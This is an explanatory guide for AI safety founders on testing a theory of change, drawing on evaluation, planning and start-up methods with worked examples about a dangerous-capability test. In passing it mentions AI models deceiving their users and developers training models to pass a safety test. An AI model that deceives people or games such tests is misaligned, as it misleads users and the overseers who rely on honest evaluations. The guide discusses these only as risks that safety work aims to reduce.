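# How founders of AI safety organisations can test their theory of change

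## What a theory of change is, and why it is hard to test in AI safety

A theory of change is an explicit account of the steps by which an organisation expects its activities to produce the result it wants. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, that result is usually a lower chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. An organisation might publish research, train newcomers or brief officials, but none of these activities lowers the risk directly. If it publishes research, for example, its founders need to explain who will use it, what those people will do differently because of it, and why that makes a disaster less likely.

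A mission statement doesn't explain how an organisation will achieve its goal. Two organisations can both aim to "reduce extinction risk from AI" while holding opposite views about how to do it, and their shared mission statement won't show which is wrong. A theory of change commits an organisation to assumptions, which are claims about the world that must hold for one step to lead to the next.

Funders and grantees often confuse a theory of change with a logic model, which is a table of a programme's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. *Theories of Change and Logic Models* (Clark and Anderson, 2004) illustrates the difference with an after-school reading programme. The logic model lists the programme as an activity and better reading scores as an outcome, perhaps with attendance in between. The theory of change has to include why attendance raises scores and how much attendance it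 takes. In the example, pupils must attend at least three days a week for at least 60 days, and the lessons must be built around literacy and a love of reading. Somebody could check that claim and find it false. The logic model contains no such claim, so a founder who wants to test a plan has to write the theory of change first.

### Where the idea comes from

The theory-of-change method grew out of the evaluation of American anti-poverty programmes. By the early 1990s foundations were paying for neighbourhood initiatives that worked on health, schooling, housing and jobs all at once, and the usual evaluation methods suited them poorly. Carol Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), a paper for the Aspen Institute, proposed that evaluators write down the theory behind such a programme in as much detail as they could, then track which of its assumptions failed and where. The institute's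 Roundtable on Community Change later developed a procedure that community groups could follow. *An Introduction to Theory of Change* describes the last steps as choosing an indicator for each precondition of the goal and writing up the theory as a narrative.

Weiss's example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. The theory is that if they are taught skills and work habits, they will get jobs. She breaks this into about fifteen smaller steps. Young people must hear of the scheme, sign up and keep attending. The trainers must be good. The trainees must absorb the lessons and then look for work in a place with decent jobs. Employers must hire them, and they must stay for more than a month. If each of fifteen steps held for nine people in ten, only about one person in five would reach the end. Real schemes had modest effects. The best of them, Weiss reports, raised employment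 by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, and a celebrated programme in San Diego was about 6 per cent ahead of its control group after two years, though some of that lead had faded by the fifth.

### Three chains in AI safety

A research group might develop a training method that makes a language model less likely to deceive its users. Its theory of change would be that the method works on today's models, AI companies adopt it because it is cheap, it keeps working as models grow more capable, and companies therefore deploy fewer systems that deceive the people in charge of them. The step from today's models to more capable ones is particularly hard to test, because the group can't run experiments on models that don't exist yet.

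AI Safety Camp is a real example of a training programme with a written theory of change. It puts newcomers into small online teams that work part-time on a project for three months. One of its organisers wrote *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* after someone pointed out, in a discussion about fundraising, that the camp had never made its theory clear enough. The post ranks learning by doing as the camp's most important mechanism, followed by meeting collaborators and then the projects' own results, which rank last because three months of part-time work is short. In a chain built on the top two mechanisms, newcomers try research in a team and gain know-how that reading does not give them, some find people to go on working with, and the field ends up with more capable researchers. The organiser can point to alumni endorsements and to a standards group that grew out of a 2023 project. The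 post does not argue for the last step, from more researchers to less risk. It either assumes that step or leaves it to the separate theory of change that each project must supply.

A policy group's chain can be much narrower. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* describes a journalist who knew exactly which official in the Biden administration an article had to reach. A group that wanted the United States and China to ban the development of superintelligence might plan for a particular official to read its brief and argue for a treaty inside the government, and then for the two countries to sign the treaty and enforce it. The post compares such work to an archery target on which each ring has perhaps five to ten times less impact than the ring inside it. If that is roughly right, work three rings out would have between about a hundredth and a thousandth of the impact of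 work at the centre. The post also warns against just looking for a plausible story. Sometimes the work doesn't lead to the intended result, and then the founder should consider changing the idea.

### Adoption, effectiveness and hidden failure

All three chains have a stretch in which other people take up what the organisation makes, and a stretch in which that uptake lowers the risk. Luc Brinkman, who founded the education project Lens Academy, and a co-author built a sequence of posts for AI safety founders around this division, beginning in March 2026. Their formula is

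impact = adoption × effectiveness

Adoption is the extent to which the intended people use, join or act on what the organisation makes. Effectiveness is how much each unit of adoption reduces the risk.

Defining effectiveness that way makes the formula a tautology, so it predicts nothing. It is also rough, because units of adoption are rarely equal, and one reader in the right ministry may matter more than ten thousand others. The formula is still useful as a reminder that the product is zero if either factor is zero, and that every new user makes matters worse if effectiveness is negative.

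*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, the third post in the sequence, names three places where a project can fail, and treats them as points on a spectrum:

- The problem is wrong. The authors' example is work on the fairness of AI systems when the main danger is misalignment, that is, systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.
- The solution is wrong. Research into the inner workings of models can be new and technically competent and still be no help.
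- The execution is poor. The idea would have worked in better hands.

Evaluators have made a similar distinction. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* sets out how Weiss later separated implementation theory from programme theory. Its example is a programme that staff carry out correctly and that gets good results, but through a different mechanism from the one its designers expected, so the theory is wrong even though the execution is fine. The designers of a social programme can at least see the good results and look for the real cause.

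Low adoption is fairly easy to notice: a founder whose tool has twelve users after six months knows that something is wrong. Low effectiveness is much harder to see. Brinkman and his co-author use the term "hidden failure" for a project that has users, citations or funding but does not reduce risk, and whose founders don't notice. They give an example for each kind of organisation. Other researchers cite a paper that turns out to be a mere novelty, a fellowship trains people for jobs that do not exist, or a legislature passes a policy that has no bearing on the risk.

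The authors acknowledge that their advice has a thin basis. They based the sequence on about 80 hours of thinking, reading and writing and 30 conversations with experts and peers, and they describe it as a distillation of their own understanding, with no quantitative study behind it. In *Co-found Lens Academy with me*, Brinkman says he is relatively new to the field, which he entered in summer 2025. The authors also promised a post on how to measure impact, but it is not listed on Brinkman's author page. The formula and the failure types are therefore best treated as vocabulary. It is plausible that hidden failure is common in AI safety, but nobody has counted the cases.

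### Why nothing plays the part of sales

A software company can learn from its monthly sales figures whether customers are adopting its product. Because its goal is to make money, it can also learn most of what it needs to know about effectiveness from the same figures. An AI safety organisation can count its users just as easily, but it has no figure for whether its work makes AI safer.

One reason a theory of change is hard to test in AI safety is that the outcome that matters, whether a catastrophe happens, becomes known too late to adjust the plan. Until then, a year without a catastrophe is about equally likely whether or not a ten-person organisation did anything useful. Weiss faced a milder form of this problem, since nobody knew how long a neighbourhood initiative would take to show results. But the results would come, and if the initiative failed, people would survive and could learn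 from it.

Other fields deal with late outcomes by measuring an intermediate result whose link to the final one is already established. Weiss's example is a programme that helps people quit smoking. Its evaluators only count how many people quit. They don't follow them for decades to see who falls ill, because medical researchers have already proved that quitting saves lives. AI safety has no such link that most of its experts accept. Brinkman and his co-author describe the field as largely pre-paradigmatic, then correct themselves in a footnote to say that it has several paradigms, none of which is widely agreed to be sufficient. Counting trained researchers, or companies that use a certain test, is therefore like counting quitters before anyone had shown that quitting saves lives. Some guesses are still better than others because, as they also point out, experts can often give specific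 reasons why a project is unlikely to help.

Counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation, is also hard to measure. One alumnus of AI Safety Camp had thought they weren't smart enough for the field, joined anyway, and now works in it full-time. The camp may have made the difference, or that person might have found another way in a year later. The San Diego evaluators could answer this sort of question because they had a control group. The camp's tenth edition accepted 192 of 420 applicants, but those it rejected are a poor control group because project leads picked the people they wanted, so the two groups differed from the start. A better design could fix that for careers, but not for the final outcome, because there is only one world and we can't observe it both with and without the organisation.

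A commenter on the third post objected that impact is not strictly harder than profit. They argued that far more people are trying to get rich and the market removes those who are bad at it, so the easy opportunities for profit have gone, while many remain in AI safety. This seems right about how hard it is to find something worth doing, but a founder also has to find out whether they are doing it. The lack of feedback that leaves good opportunities open also allows useless projects to continue.

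### Not knowing the sign

Some experienced people in the field think that, besides the risk that a project achieves nothing, there is uncertainty about whether its total effect is good or bad, which is called sign uncertainty.

In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a well-defined project could be 60 per cent likely to help, or whether the odds were nearer 51 to 49. Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, thought they were worse than 51 to 49. He said that even work that sounds safe, such as alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), could backfire. It might draw people away from a different approach that would have worked, or persuade a company that it had solved the problem when it hadn't. Wiblin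 added that a small group could use better control over AI to seize power, and Karnofsky agreed. Projects can also backfire in more ordinary ways, such as when a researcher does good work but annoys the one person whose support mattered.

Brinkman and his co-author open their post with Karnofsky's estimate of a 49 per cent chance that his actions are making things worse, but they leave out his qualifications. The estimate was about effects on the whole long-run future, and he allowed that 60 to 40 becomes more reasonable as the scope of the hoped-for impact shrinks. He also accepted that doing much more of everything would probably beat 51 to 49, because errors in different directions partly cancel. The arithmetic supports this: if 10,000 independent projects of equal size each had a 51 per cent chance of helping, their combined effect would be positive about 98 per cent of the time. However,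 projects that share a mistaken assumption are not independent, and a founder with only one project still faces the odds for that project alone.

Jesse Clifton had a different kind of doubt, although the same post attributes his case to "similar reasons". He led the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks (futures with astronomical amounts of suffering), until he stepped down in January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), a statement he shared with his successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, he explained that over about a year he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of work to reduce s-risks, meaning whether it decreases or increases total expected suffering. Karnofsky still has a reason to continue because he puts the odds a little above even, whereas Clifton sees no grounds for judging whether they are above or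 below even. Clifton was most confident of this about s-risk work. He called the same conclusion plausible for efforts to improve total welfare in general, and he was not confident that animal welfare, where he planned to lead grantmaking at the funder Polaris Ventures, was an exception.

His colleagues knew the same arguments but disagreed with one another, and no available experiment could have settled the question. The other members of the conceptual research team came to a similar view to his, while the board and the rest of the staff did not. Cook and Taylor wrote that they took the arguments seriously and remained convinced that the mission should continue. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) was raising money for its 2026 work at the end of that year.

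### What is left to test

A founder can test the intermediate steps. In the same interview, Karnofsky was optimistic about these, saying that much safety work now consists of well-defined problems and that the people working on one will know whether they have solved it. This is compatible with his pessimism about knowing whether the work helps or harms overall, because a team can establish that its classifier blocks a certain kind of misuse without knowing whether the world is better off for it.

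Tests of this sort are better at refuting a theory of change than at confirming it. If the official never reads the brief, that chain is broken, however sound its later steps were, but if she does read it, the later steps are as uncertain as before. A programme can also work by several routes at once, so one broken chain may not refute the whole theory. Weiss advised evaluators to follow every route and give one up only when its effects had faded. Having several routes can also tempt founders to explain away failure. AI Safety Camp lists five mechanisms, and an organisation with five can always fall back on another when one fails. Weiss saw that loosely worded theories would be hard to refute, and wanted them to state what they do not assume as well as what they do. Founders who do this can then choose which assumptions to test first.

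A founder cannot directly test the final link, from the last observable step to a lower risk, and has only argument and other people's judgement to rely on. Effects that the chain leaves out are also hard to test. The research group with its method against deception can find out whether the method works on current models, what it costs to run, and whether companies will use it. It cannot test in the same way whether a company that adopts the method will feel safe enough to release its next model six months sooner.

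## Writing out the assumptions and choosing which to test

Founders tend to write a theory of change forwards, from what the organisation already does to a safer world. Working backwards is better. Going forwards, they can keep the activity they like and look for something good that might follow from it. Going backwards, they have to ask at every step what would actually bring the next one about. The procedure is:

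1. Write the intended result as a change that an outsider could observe, with a date.
2. Write what would have to happen just before it, and who would have to do it.
3. Keep going back until you reach something the organisation can do itself.
4. Under each arrow, write what must be true for one step to lead to the next.
5. Beside each of these assumptions, write the evidence for it and what would show it to be false.

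Suppose a non-profit wants to build a test for dangerous AI capabilities, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Its goal is for developers to hold back dangerous models they would otherwise have released. For that to happen, whoever decides on a release must see the test's result in time and act on it. This requires the developer or a regulator to run the test, which must first exist and be able to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. The links between these steps rest on shakier assumptions. Somebody has to get access to the model weeks before its release, a bad result has to outweigh the cost of a delay, and no rival can be about to release an equally dangerous model anyway.

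Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan developed a version of this in *Discovery-Driven Planning* (1995) for companies entering markets they know little about, using the Japanese firm Kao's move into floppy disks as the worked example. McGrath's talk *Discovery Driven Planning* gives the steps in order. The team defines success, chooses the unit it will produce, works back to what would have to be true, specifies what that means in practice, and records its assumptions in a checklist as it goes. McGrath allows success to be defined as impact, or an amount of behavioural change, three to five years ahead, instead of profit.

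Discovery-driven planning adds quantities to the backward chain. Suppose the non-profit's founders define success as changing three release decisions in three years, and think that one in twenty runs of the test would change a decision. Then somebody has to run the test on about sixty models before release, or twenty a year. If only a handful of developers build models that could have the capability, the founders have found a serious problem before hiring anyone.

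### Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

RAND, a research institute that advises the American military, faced a harder version of this task when it helped the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the resulting method. The researchers read the Army's draft concept for future warfare, interviewed the people who had developed it, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of which were implicit. One of the implicit assumptions was that the United States would at least roughly match any enemy in long-range weapons.

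They call an assumption important only if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it turned out to be false, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The Army's assumption that it would fight alongside allies was not important in this sense. The Army spent a lot of money preparing for it, but its concept would have been much the same if it fought alone. The concept did depend on the long-range weapons working. Of their nine example assumptions, only the implicit ones were arguably important.

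They advise finding such assumptions by looking at the plan's choices and asking what would make each one right. "We will stress offensive operations" is a choice because an army could do the opposite. No army sets out to produce bad soldiers, so "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" isn't a choice. Likewise, a founder won't find an assumption to test in "we will do rigorous research". But "We will publish the test" is a choice, and it assumes that developers won't train their models to pass the test.

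Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, adds that an outsider who is shown the list, and told that it contains every assumption the team could think of, will often point out an obvious one that is missing. It also warns that a plan creates assumptions of its own. If the non-profit decides to rely on confidential access to unreleased models, it assumes that a developer will keep granting access after an embarrassing result. In late 2000 Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market turned before the company had finished doing so.

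Assumption-based planning suits a new organisation less well than an established one, because Dewar and colleagues designed it to improve existing plans and say that tentative plans reveal fewer of the assumptions that matter. A founder with only a rough idea should therefore write the backward chain first and then apply RAND's questions to it. Dewar and colleagues also concede that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and rely instead on whether planners find it useful.

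Some theories of change in AI safety are already written as bare lists of assumptions. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has an entry on "iterative alignment", the practice of nudging models towards better behaviour by correcting their outputs. It estimates that more than 500 full-time workers do this. The entry's theory of change is a list of about a dozen assumptions, including that deception is hard for a model that has had no practice at it, and that tuning a model towards what we want will also steer it away from what we don't want. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so people who do the work might reject the wording. Still, the list allows even a newcomer to disagree with a specific assumption.

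### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique, and argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that projects fail partly because people are reluctant to voice reservations during planning. The leader announces that the project has failed. Everyone writes down reasons alone, then they take turns reading one out, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. *The Pre-Mortem*, an NWS handout based on an earlier book by Klein, allows about an hour for the exercise and requires the imagined failure to be a "complete, total, embarrassing disaster".

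In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, participants produced about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. A team that would have listed ten causes of failure might list thirteen after a premortem, but the extra three could all be implausible. The study is the source of the common claim that a premortem makes predictions 30 per cent more accurate. It is the only research that Klein's article cites, and Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein misreports it when he says that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

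There is better evidence that premortems reduce confidence. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) reports an experiment in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. By Collins's account, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. When the students went on to think of solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group. Klein was testing his own technique. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop without him, though Veinott worked on both papers. In that study, 53 students evaluated a plan for responding to a university security breach, and those who did a premortem lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did a filler task. A second experiment,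 with 43 students, found no detectable difference between groups and individuals. This is mildly encouraging for a solo founder, although a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

Lower confidence is only useful to a founder who was overconfident. The nearest thing to evidence that premortems improve foresight is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave it 45 minutes to list the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel that scored the lists blind judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both creative and plausible. Those teams were also better at naming the rare, damaging events that had occurred in the historical case on which the exercise was based.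 EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 real premortems from the Savannah River Site and favoured the method, but its members were the people using it.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports that a premortem reduces overconfidence but makes people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. In AI safety, many participants will probably blame a loss of funding. A founder can counter this by asking everyone for at least one failure that begins with the team being wrong about something.

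*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, during a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons concerned overcomplicated games, yet surprisingly few teams made their games simpler. A premortem is more useful if it gives founders a few new assumptions to test than if they only write a fix beside each worry, which can easily make them feel better.

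### Ranking them

The list may now have thirty entries. Dewar and colleagues advise against cutting it early. When they do cut it, they keep the assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period of the plan. For those that no test can settle yet, they name signposts, outside events that would show an assumption is failing.

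Start-ups often use a simple grid to choose which assumptions to test, with importance on one axis and evidence on the other. The founders write each assumption on a sticky note, place it on the grid, and start with the corner for high importance and little evidence, where the riskiest assumption is. The exercise takes an afternoon. Its main weakness is that the founders who place the notes already believe in the plan.

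Combining the grid's two ratings into one score can give very different assumptions the same priority. *Discovery-driven planning worksheet* (Horn and Staker, 2014), a form for schools that want to change how they teach, has users rate each assumption from 1 to 3 for risk and for confidence, average the two, and put those with an average near 1 first. But a crucial assumption that everyone is sure of averages 2, and so does a trivial one that nobody has looked into. Keeping the ratings in separate columns would work better. The worksheet also describes a confidence score of 3 as having no idea whether the assumption is correct, which makes a 3 hard to distinguish from a 1.

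RAND's two criteria and the grid both leave out how much time or money a test takes. Rita McGrath describes a checklist that puts the "deal killers" near the top, together with assumptions that are cheap to test. For example, suppose the non-profit could spend one week asking developers whether any result would change a release, with a 60 per cent chance of learning that none would. It could also spend twelve weeks on a prototype, with a 40 per cent chance of learning that the test can't be made valid. If either failure would end the project, doing the interviews first takes 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.8 weeks on average, and doing the prototype first takes 12 + 0.6 × 1 = 12.6. The general rule is to divide the time or money each test takes by its chance of ending the project, and start with the test that has the smallest result. Technical founders often build the prototype first because they enjoy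 building.

An arrow can also depend on several claims, which a tree shows better than a list. The idea comes from the safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use. The founders write a claim at the top, such as "a bad result will delay a release", split it into the smaller claims it depends on, and continue until each branch ends in a piece of evidence or an empty space where evidence is missing.

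An elaborate tree can look more rigorous than it is. Nuclear engineers in the United States can use a mature science to show that a new reactor design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years, as they are required to do. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* argues that nobody can yet make a comparable case for sufficiently advanced AI, and likens the attempt to estimating a reactor's risk without nuclear physics. A founder's tree will have the same gap in the science near the top. A tree is worth drawing for the one or two arrows the plan depends on most, and the grid is enough for the rest.

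### Multiplying the chances

The non-profit's founders now put a number on each of their main assumptions. Each figure is conditional on the earlier ones:

- The test is valid: 0.6.
- A developer or regulator runs it: 0.5.
- The result changes a release decision: 0.4. (Ten runs with a one-in-twenty chance each would give about this figure.)
- Nobody else would have built an equivalent test: 0.5.

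The product, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, is the chance that the non-profit changes a release decision. It doesn't include the final link, from a changed decision to a lower risk of catastrophe.

Now suppose that every figure is 0.2 too high, which seems a forgivable error in a guess. The true product is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0072, about eight times lower. The same hopeful people made all four guesses, so the errors may all point the same way instead of partly cancelling. Buehler and colleagues (1994) describe earlier research in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. *Backward planning*, a later study of how people predict when they will finish a task, reports that people gave unbiased estimates when researchers prompted them to use their past completion times, but that this only works when there is a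 set of comparable projects, which is fairly rare. The non-profit could at least count how many earlier capability tests developers adopted.

The opposite objection is that splitting a plan into many stages can understate its chances. Ten stages at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.11, and a critic who wanted a lower number could split the plan into twenty. People are reluctant to write 0.98 even for a nearly certain step, and they tend to forget that a plan may succeed by a route they didn't list.

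They also forget that each figure should be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions are favourable, in which case the first three figures should each be 0.2 higher, or bad, in which case they should each be 0.2 lower. The product of the three is then either 0.336 or 0.024. The average is 0.18, compared with 0.12 in the original estimate, which raises the overall chance from 0.06 to 0.09. If the test has proved valid and a developer has run it, conditions are probably favourable, so the third figure should have been about 0.53. In this example, however, the fourth figure should be lower in favourable conditions, because somebody else is more likely to build such a test if developers are keen on them. If the fourth figure is 0.3 in favourable conditions and 0.7 in bad ones, the overall chance is 0.059, close to the original estimate.

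So neither objection is always right, and people disagree about whether invented numbers like these should guide action at all. Planners using Dewar's method ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail, without estimating how likely the plan is to succeed. Numbers are useful because they expose disagreement. Two co-founders can both call a step "likely" when one means 0.5 and the other 0.9, and they may not find out until they write it down. But the product of the numbers is unstable. Lowering all four figures by 0.2 gives 0.0072, while raising them all by 0.2 gives 0.235, which is more than thirty times as high, so choosing a project that scored 0.06 over one that scored 0.05 would be silly. The numbers are more useful for finding the step that most affects the result, and for deciding how much a test of that step is worth.

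### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the founders run a test first. Suppose success would be worth 100, a year of work costs 40, and the plan has a 0.5 chance of succeeding. Going ahead is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 on average and stopping is worth 0, so without a test the founders should go ahead.

A good plan earns 100 − 40 = 60 and a bad one loses 40. With a test, the founders go ahead only if the plan passes, so they earn 60 on the good plans that pass and lose 40 on the bad plans that pass:

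| Test | Good plans that pass | Bad plans that pass | Value of the decision | Added by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10 | – |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 20 |
| Fairly good | 80% | 30% | 0.4 × 60 − 0.15 × 40 = 18 | 8 |
| Lenient | 90% | 80% | 0.45 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 11 | 1 |

These values don't include the cost of the test. If the team's time costs 40 a year, no test of this plan can be worth more than six months of work. The fairly good test is worth about ten weeks, and the lenient one about nine days. The lenient test is worth so little because most bad plans pass it, as well as nine in ten good ones. Advice from flattering reviewers has the same defect. If 85 per cent of bad plans passed, the test would add nothing, because a plan that failed it would still have a 0.4 chance of being good, which is the point at which the founders break even.

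Overconfidence can lead founders to skip a useful test. Founders who put their plan's chance of success at 0.9 expect to gain 50 by going ahead. If the plan failed the fairly good test, they would still give it a 0.72 chance and carry on, so they see no value in running the test. If the real chance is 0.5, skipping it reduces their expected gain by 8. This is a good reason to do the premortem before deciding which tests are worth running.

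Testing is also worth more when a bad plan could do harm. If a bad plan would do damage worth 20 on top of its cost, going ahead without testing is worth nothing on average, and the fairly good test adds 15 instead of 8.

### Writing a stop rule

All of these values depend on the founders actually stopping when the plan fails. By the time the result arrives they may have staff and a public announcement behind them, and almost any result leaves room for a hopeful reading. A stop rule is a result, written down before the test, that will end or change the project. The non-profit's might read:

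> By 31 March we will ask eight developers and regulators to run our prototype before their next release, and to tell us in writing which result would delay it. We will count silence as a refusal. If fewer than two agree, we will stop building the test and spend April looking for a different project. Our outside adviser will decide whether an answer counts.

The threshold is two agreements because the founders should continue only if the chance that the plan is good is above the break-even point of 40 per cent. Suppose each organisation has a 40 per cent chance of agreeing if the plan is good and a 10 per cent chance if it is bad. Starting from even odds, the chance that the plan is good is 19 per cent after one agreement and 58 per cent after two. About 89 per cent of good plans and 19 per cent of bad ones would pass, and given the earlier payoffs, the test raises the expected value by about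 13. The inputs are guesses, but the founders have to make them before they know which answer they want.

The other parts of the rule make it harder for founders to avoid a negative result. Without a date, they can always wait for one more reply. Unless silence counts as a no, a project that nobody cares about can never fail the test. An outside adviser can help interpret answers like "very interesting, let's stay in touch", which a tired founder is likely to read as a yes.

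About one in nine good plans would fail this test, which is a reason to write down in advance which results would change the project and which would end it. If six of the eight organisations refuse but say they would run a test for a different capability, the founders might, under that rule, return to the second arrow of their chain and keep most of their work.

### After the document is finished

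Teams tend to neglect a theory of change after writing it. It usually shows a route to the goal without saying who will do what by when, so nothing in their ordinary work sends them back to it. Dewar found that even successful organisations forget the assumptions that made a plan work, because these become routine and nobody thinks to question them. *Discovery-Driven Growth*, a book by McGrath and MacMillan, pairs the assumption checklist with a chart of checkpoints at which the team reviews it. In the chapter *Actively Managing and Redirecting Projects*, they argue that the plan documents do little by themselves, and that the benefit comes from using them to get the team and other knowledgeable people to learn. The *Founder Toolkit*, a list of resources for AI safety organisations, includes a free tool that drafts a theory of change from documents a founder uploads. This saves writing time,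 but the draft will probably miss assumptions that nobody wrote down. It also lets co-founders skip the argument that would have revealed their disagreements.

Many of these documents also rest on a single route to impact. Suppose the non-profit found a second, equally promising route, in which insurers ask for the test's result before they will cover a developer. The overall chance would rise from 0.06 to about 0.114. It wouldn't quite double, because both routes need the test to be valid. But four people who pursue two routes have half as much time for each, and may do both badly. They could instead name the insurers in the stop rule as the next people to call if the developers say no.

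## Trials with users and small first programmes

The founders of the imaginary non-profit now have a ranked list of assumptions, several of which concern what other people will do. These are usually the easiest to test, because the founders can email those people. Start-ups have four common ways of testing such assumptions: an interview, an offer of a product that doesn't exist yet, a service that the founders perform by hand, and a rough prototype. These tests take from half an hour to a few months, and they can show whether people will adopt a product but not whether it is effective.

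### Asking for more than an opinion

Rob Fitzpatrick's *The Mom Test*, a handbook on talking to customers, tells founders to ask about past behaviour instead of opinions. A mother will praise her child's business idea even if it is bad, but she has no reason to misreport what she bought last month. Safety staff at AI companies may be just as kind, and will probably say yes if founders ask whether an independent test would be useful. The founders would learn more by asking when an outside result last delayed a release, who made that decision and how long the delay lasted. A policy group could ask an official which document he relied on for the last AI briefing he wrote, and who sent it to him. A group that builds research tools could ask a researcher which tool she last installed and what it replaced.

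An interview is a pass if the person describes a recent occasion when they had the problem and spent time or money on it. If nobody at the company can remember an outside result delaying anything, the founders have found a weak step in their theory of change with only a few calls. That isn't conclusive, since the company may never have had a good test to act on.

An offer goes further, because it asks people to give something up. The founders say they haven't built the test yet, and ask for a fee, a slot in the release schedule or two days of an engineer's time. Few officials can pay or promise anything, but an official can ask for a memo by a certain date, or introduce the founders to her boss, which puts a little of her reputation at risk. The offer passes if a named person commits to something by a set date, and fails if the reply is only "We'd love to see it when it's ready".

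A commitment is better evidence than praise that a company will use a test, because people also praise things they will never use. Suppose the founders give a company a 30 per cent chance of using the test. If 95 per cent of future users would praise the idea, and so would 80 per cent of everyone else, praise raises that chance to only 34 per cent. If half of future users would set aside an engineer now, but only 5 per cent of everyone else would, agreement raises the chance from 30 to 81 per cent. Refusal lowers it only to 18 per cent, because many future users would be too busy to spare an engineer.

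The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which tried in 2020 and 2021 to help people found organisations that would benefit the long-term future, found that early interest often didn't lead to commitment. In one trial, its staff took 15 promising ideas and looked for a respected "patron" to advise on each and an entrepreneur to found it. About 80 per cent of the patrons they contacted were interested, but 44 per cent decided it was the wrong time to commit and 22 per cent became less keen as they discussed the details. Of 50 potential founders, 90 per cent replied and 24 per cent applied. A patron assessed candidates for only one of the 15 ideas. The project was partly responsible, because its staff didn't know how long it would exist and so couldn't promise ongoing support.

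### Doing it by hand, then building something

The non-profit could provide its service by hand before writing any software. Two biologists could question a model for a week and send the company a four-page memo. The founders pass this test if the company changes something because of the memo or asks for another, but not if it only thanks them.

Jade Leung, one of the three people who ran the entrepreneurship project, did something similar in the summer of 2020. She advised three existing start-ups on their theory of change, measures of impact and strategy, and offered help with hiring. The teams rated the sessions very useful. She stopped anyway because she thought the teams would mostly have had the same discussions later without her, and could have found reasonable support elsewhere.

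A prototype, even a rough one, tests whether people will use the product without the founders present. The founders should hand it over, stop sending reminders and check a month later whether people are using it. The non-profit's prototype would pass if it completed one run on a model that a company was about to release, since a run on an old model could be a favour. For a research tool, the second use is better evidence than the first, because researchers often try new tools out of curiosity.

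### When there are only a few customers

All this advice comes from markets with thousands of potential customers, whereas an AI safety organisation may have a dozen. Andon Labs, a start-up that sells mainly to AI safety researchers, went through Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and coaches new companies. *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, by its co-founder Lukas Petersson, describes how the company's first idea failed. Three weeks later it was earning revenue from something else, although he says it has still not entirely found a concrete idea. It did find a customer it liked building things for, largely through introductions from people in AI safety, and it found its second big customer through the Y Combinator network.

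Y Combinator tells founders that 100 passionate users are better than a million average ones. Petersson points out that this assumes a company can grow beyond the 100 once it has learnt from them, which it can't do if they are the whole market. His solution is to follow another piece of Y Combinator advice and charge more. He argues that customers who want the product will try to negotiate the price down before they give up on it, and that in AI safety they often have no competing product to switch to. This makes a high price a decent test of demand, because customers who haggle show that they want the product and roughly how much they value it. A token price is a weaker test, since a customer may accept it just to help a friend. Charging a high price works less well as a test with academics who have no budget, because they may want the product badly but have no money to offer.

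Petersson also thinks the advice to "do things that don't scale" is especially important in AI safety, because the problems lie mostly in the future and a company must be ready to change its ideas. Founders may struggle to tell whether they have made something people want when the danger it addresses hasn't arrived. His evidence is one company's experience, and he presents it as no more than that.

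A small market also changes what a refusal means. If only five companies could use the non-profit's test and all five refuse, the founders have asked every possible user, so an unlucky sample can't explain the result. The companies will keep refusing until something changes there. But if the founders show all five a bad prototype, they have nobody left to show a good one to. They should start with people whose refusal wouldn't lose them a potential user, such as a former employee of one of the companies or an academic group.

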